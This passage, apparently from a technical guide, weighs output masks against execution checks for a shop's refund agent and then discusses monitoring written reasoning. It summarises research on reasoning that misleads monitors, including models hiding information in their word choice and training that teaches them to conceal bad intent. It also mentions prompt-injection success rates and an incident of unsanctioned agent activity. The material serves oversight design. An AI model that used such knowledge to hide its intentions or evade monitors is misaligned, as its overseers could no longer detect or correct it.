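| Wrong refund within all limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dangerous advice in the message | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An ordinary schema can prevent only a minority of the errors that execution checks catch. In customer-service tests, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, some for more than one reason. A mask could have prevented the 551 that were malformed or named a tool the agent didn't have. Of all the stopped calls, 572 lacked authority, often because the customer hadn't confirmed, 411 came before a required step, and 313 broke an outright prohibition. Others conflicted with the current state, such as an attempt to cancel a flight that had already left.

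Masking avoids the retries that follow a refused call. When LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. Explaining the broken rule reduced this to 144 calls for 104 actions. A state-dependent mask would have kept the model from writing any of those calls, if the records were available in time.

The mask also hides what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose the model would have requested a refund of 500 euros, but the grammar allows only whole amounts up to 50. The model writes "5" and "0", the mask blocks the second zero, and the call goes through for 50. The customer receives 50 euros instead of 500, and the log contains nothing unusual. Without the mask, a validator would have rejected the request for 500 and left a record for staff. The shop can reduce this risk by letting the model choose "escalate" before it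 writes an amount, and by logging how much probability the mask removed.

LeanGuard tests a more open way to correct an amount. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the method can suggest 40, but only when the task allows a smaller amount. It makes the correction in a separate step, so the original request remains visible, and includes a proof that the rules permit the correction.

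Besides allowing or denying a proposed tool call, an execution check can refer it to a person, as *Agentao* (2026) does. Checks can also cover what a permitted tool does while it runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. A mask on the agent's output controls which program the agent starts but not what that program does afterward.

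Both approaches can prevent useful work if the limits are too tight. In attack tests where LeanGuard allowed agents to read data but not change it, direct prompt injections succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, down from 57.9 percent. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of those tasks required changing data.

For the shop, the payment service should enforce the limits, and the mask should prevent the model from writing requests that the service would reject. If the budget allows only one, the service's check at execution is the better choice because it also covers requests from other programs.

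### Decisions without written reasoning

Limiting a model's actions doesn't reveal why it chose a permitted one. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved the refund. A model that reasons in writing might write, "A manager has approved this, so I don't need to check the date." A monitor (a person or another model) could read that sentence and stop the payment. A decision model returns only "approve" with a probability of 0.97, which looks the same as a well-founded approval.

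In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) consider monitoring written reasoning one of the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI. They cite an incident of unsanctioned activity by AI agents that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if the monitor had been running. An agent that made every decision in one pass would produce no written reasoning, so such a monitor could read only its actions.

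Written reasoning is an imperfect record, however. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it can mislead:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs the extra tokens for its computation, but their text doesn't describe that computation.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words, where a reader won't notice it.

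Training that penalizes particular content in a model's reasoning can make this worse. It can teach the model to hide a bad intention without changing its behavior, according to 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, which Davies and Bearman cite.

Recent models have also become harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models and can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible. Models that reason in writing may therefore be losing some of their advantage over decision models, at least for oversight.

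Even accurate reasoning helps only if the monitor can judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges assess analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. For one model's analyses, they chose the right label 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Across three models' analyses, they recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

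In a second experiment, some questions included a hint from a supposed authority, and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't show any benefit from reading the reasoning. The sets were small and the models had open weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

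Davies and Bearman propose measuring directly how much the reasoning helps, by comparing a monitor that reads it with one that sees only the actions. The shop could do this with old refunds whose errors it already knows. If the reasoning doesn't help the monitor find more errors, leaving it out does little to weaken oversight.

When a model gives no written reasoning, staff can still test its decision by changing one fact in the input and running it again. If removing the sentence about the manager lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.97 to 0.20, that sentence strongly influenced the result. These tests reveal only the influences that someone thinks to check, while written reasoning can reveal unexpected ones. For refunds under 50 euros with a daily cap, occasional tests are probably enough. For a large refund that the shop can't recover, it makes sense to have a model reason in writing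 and a person read the case before the shop pays.
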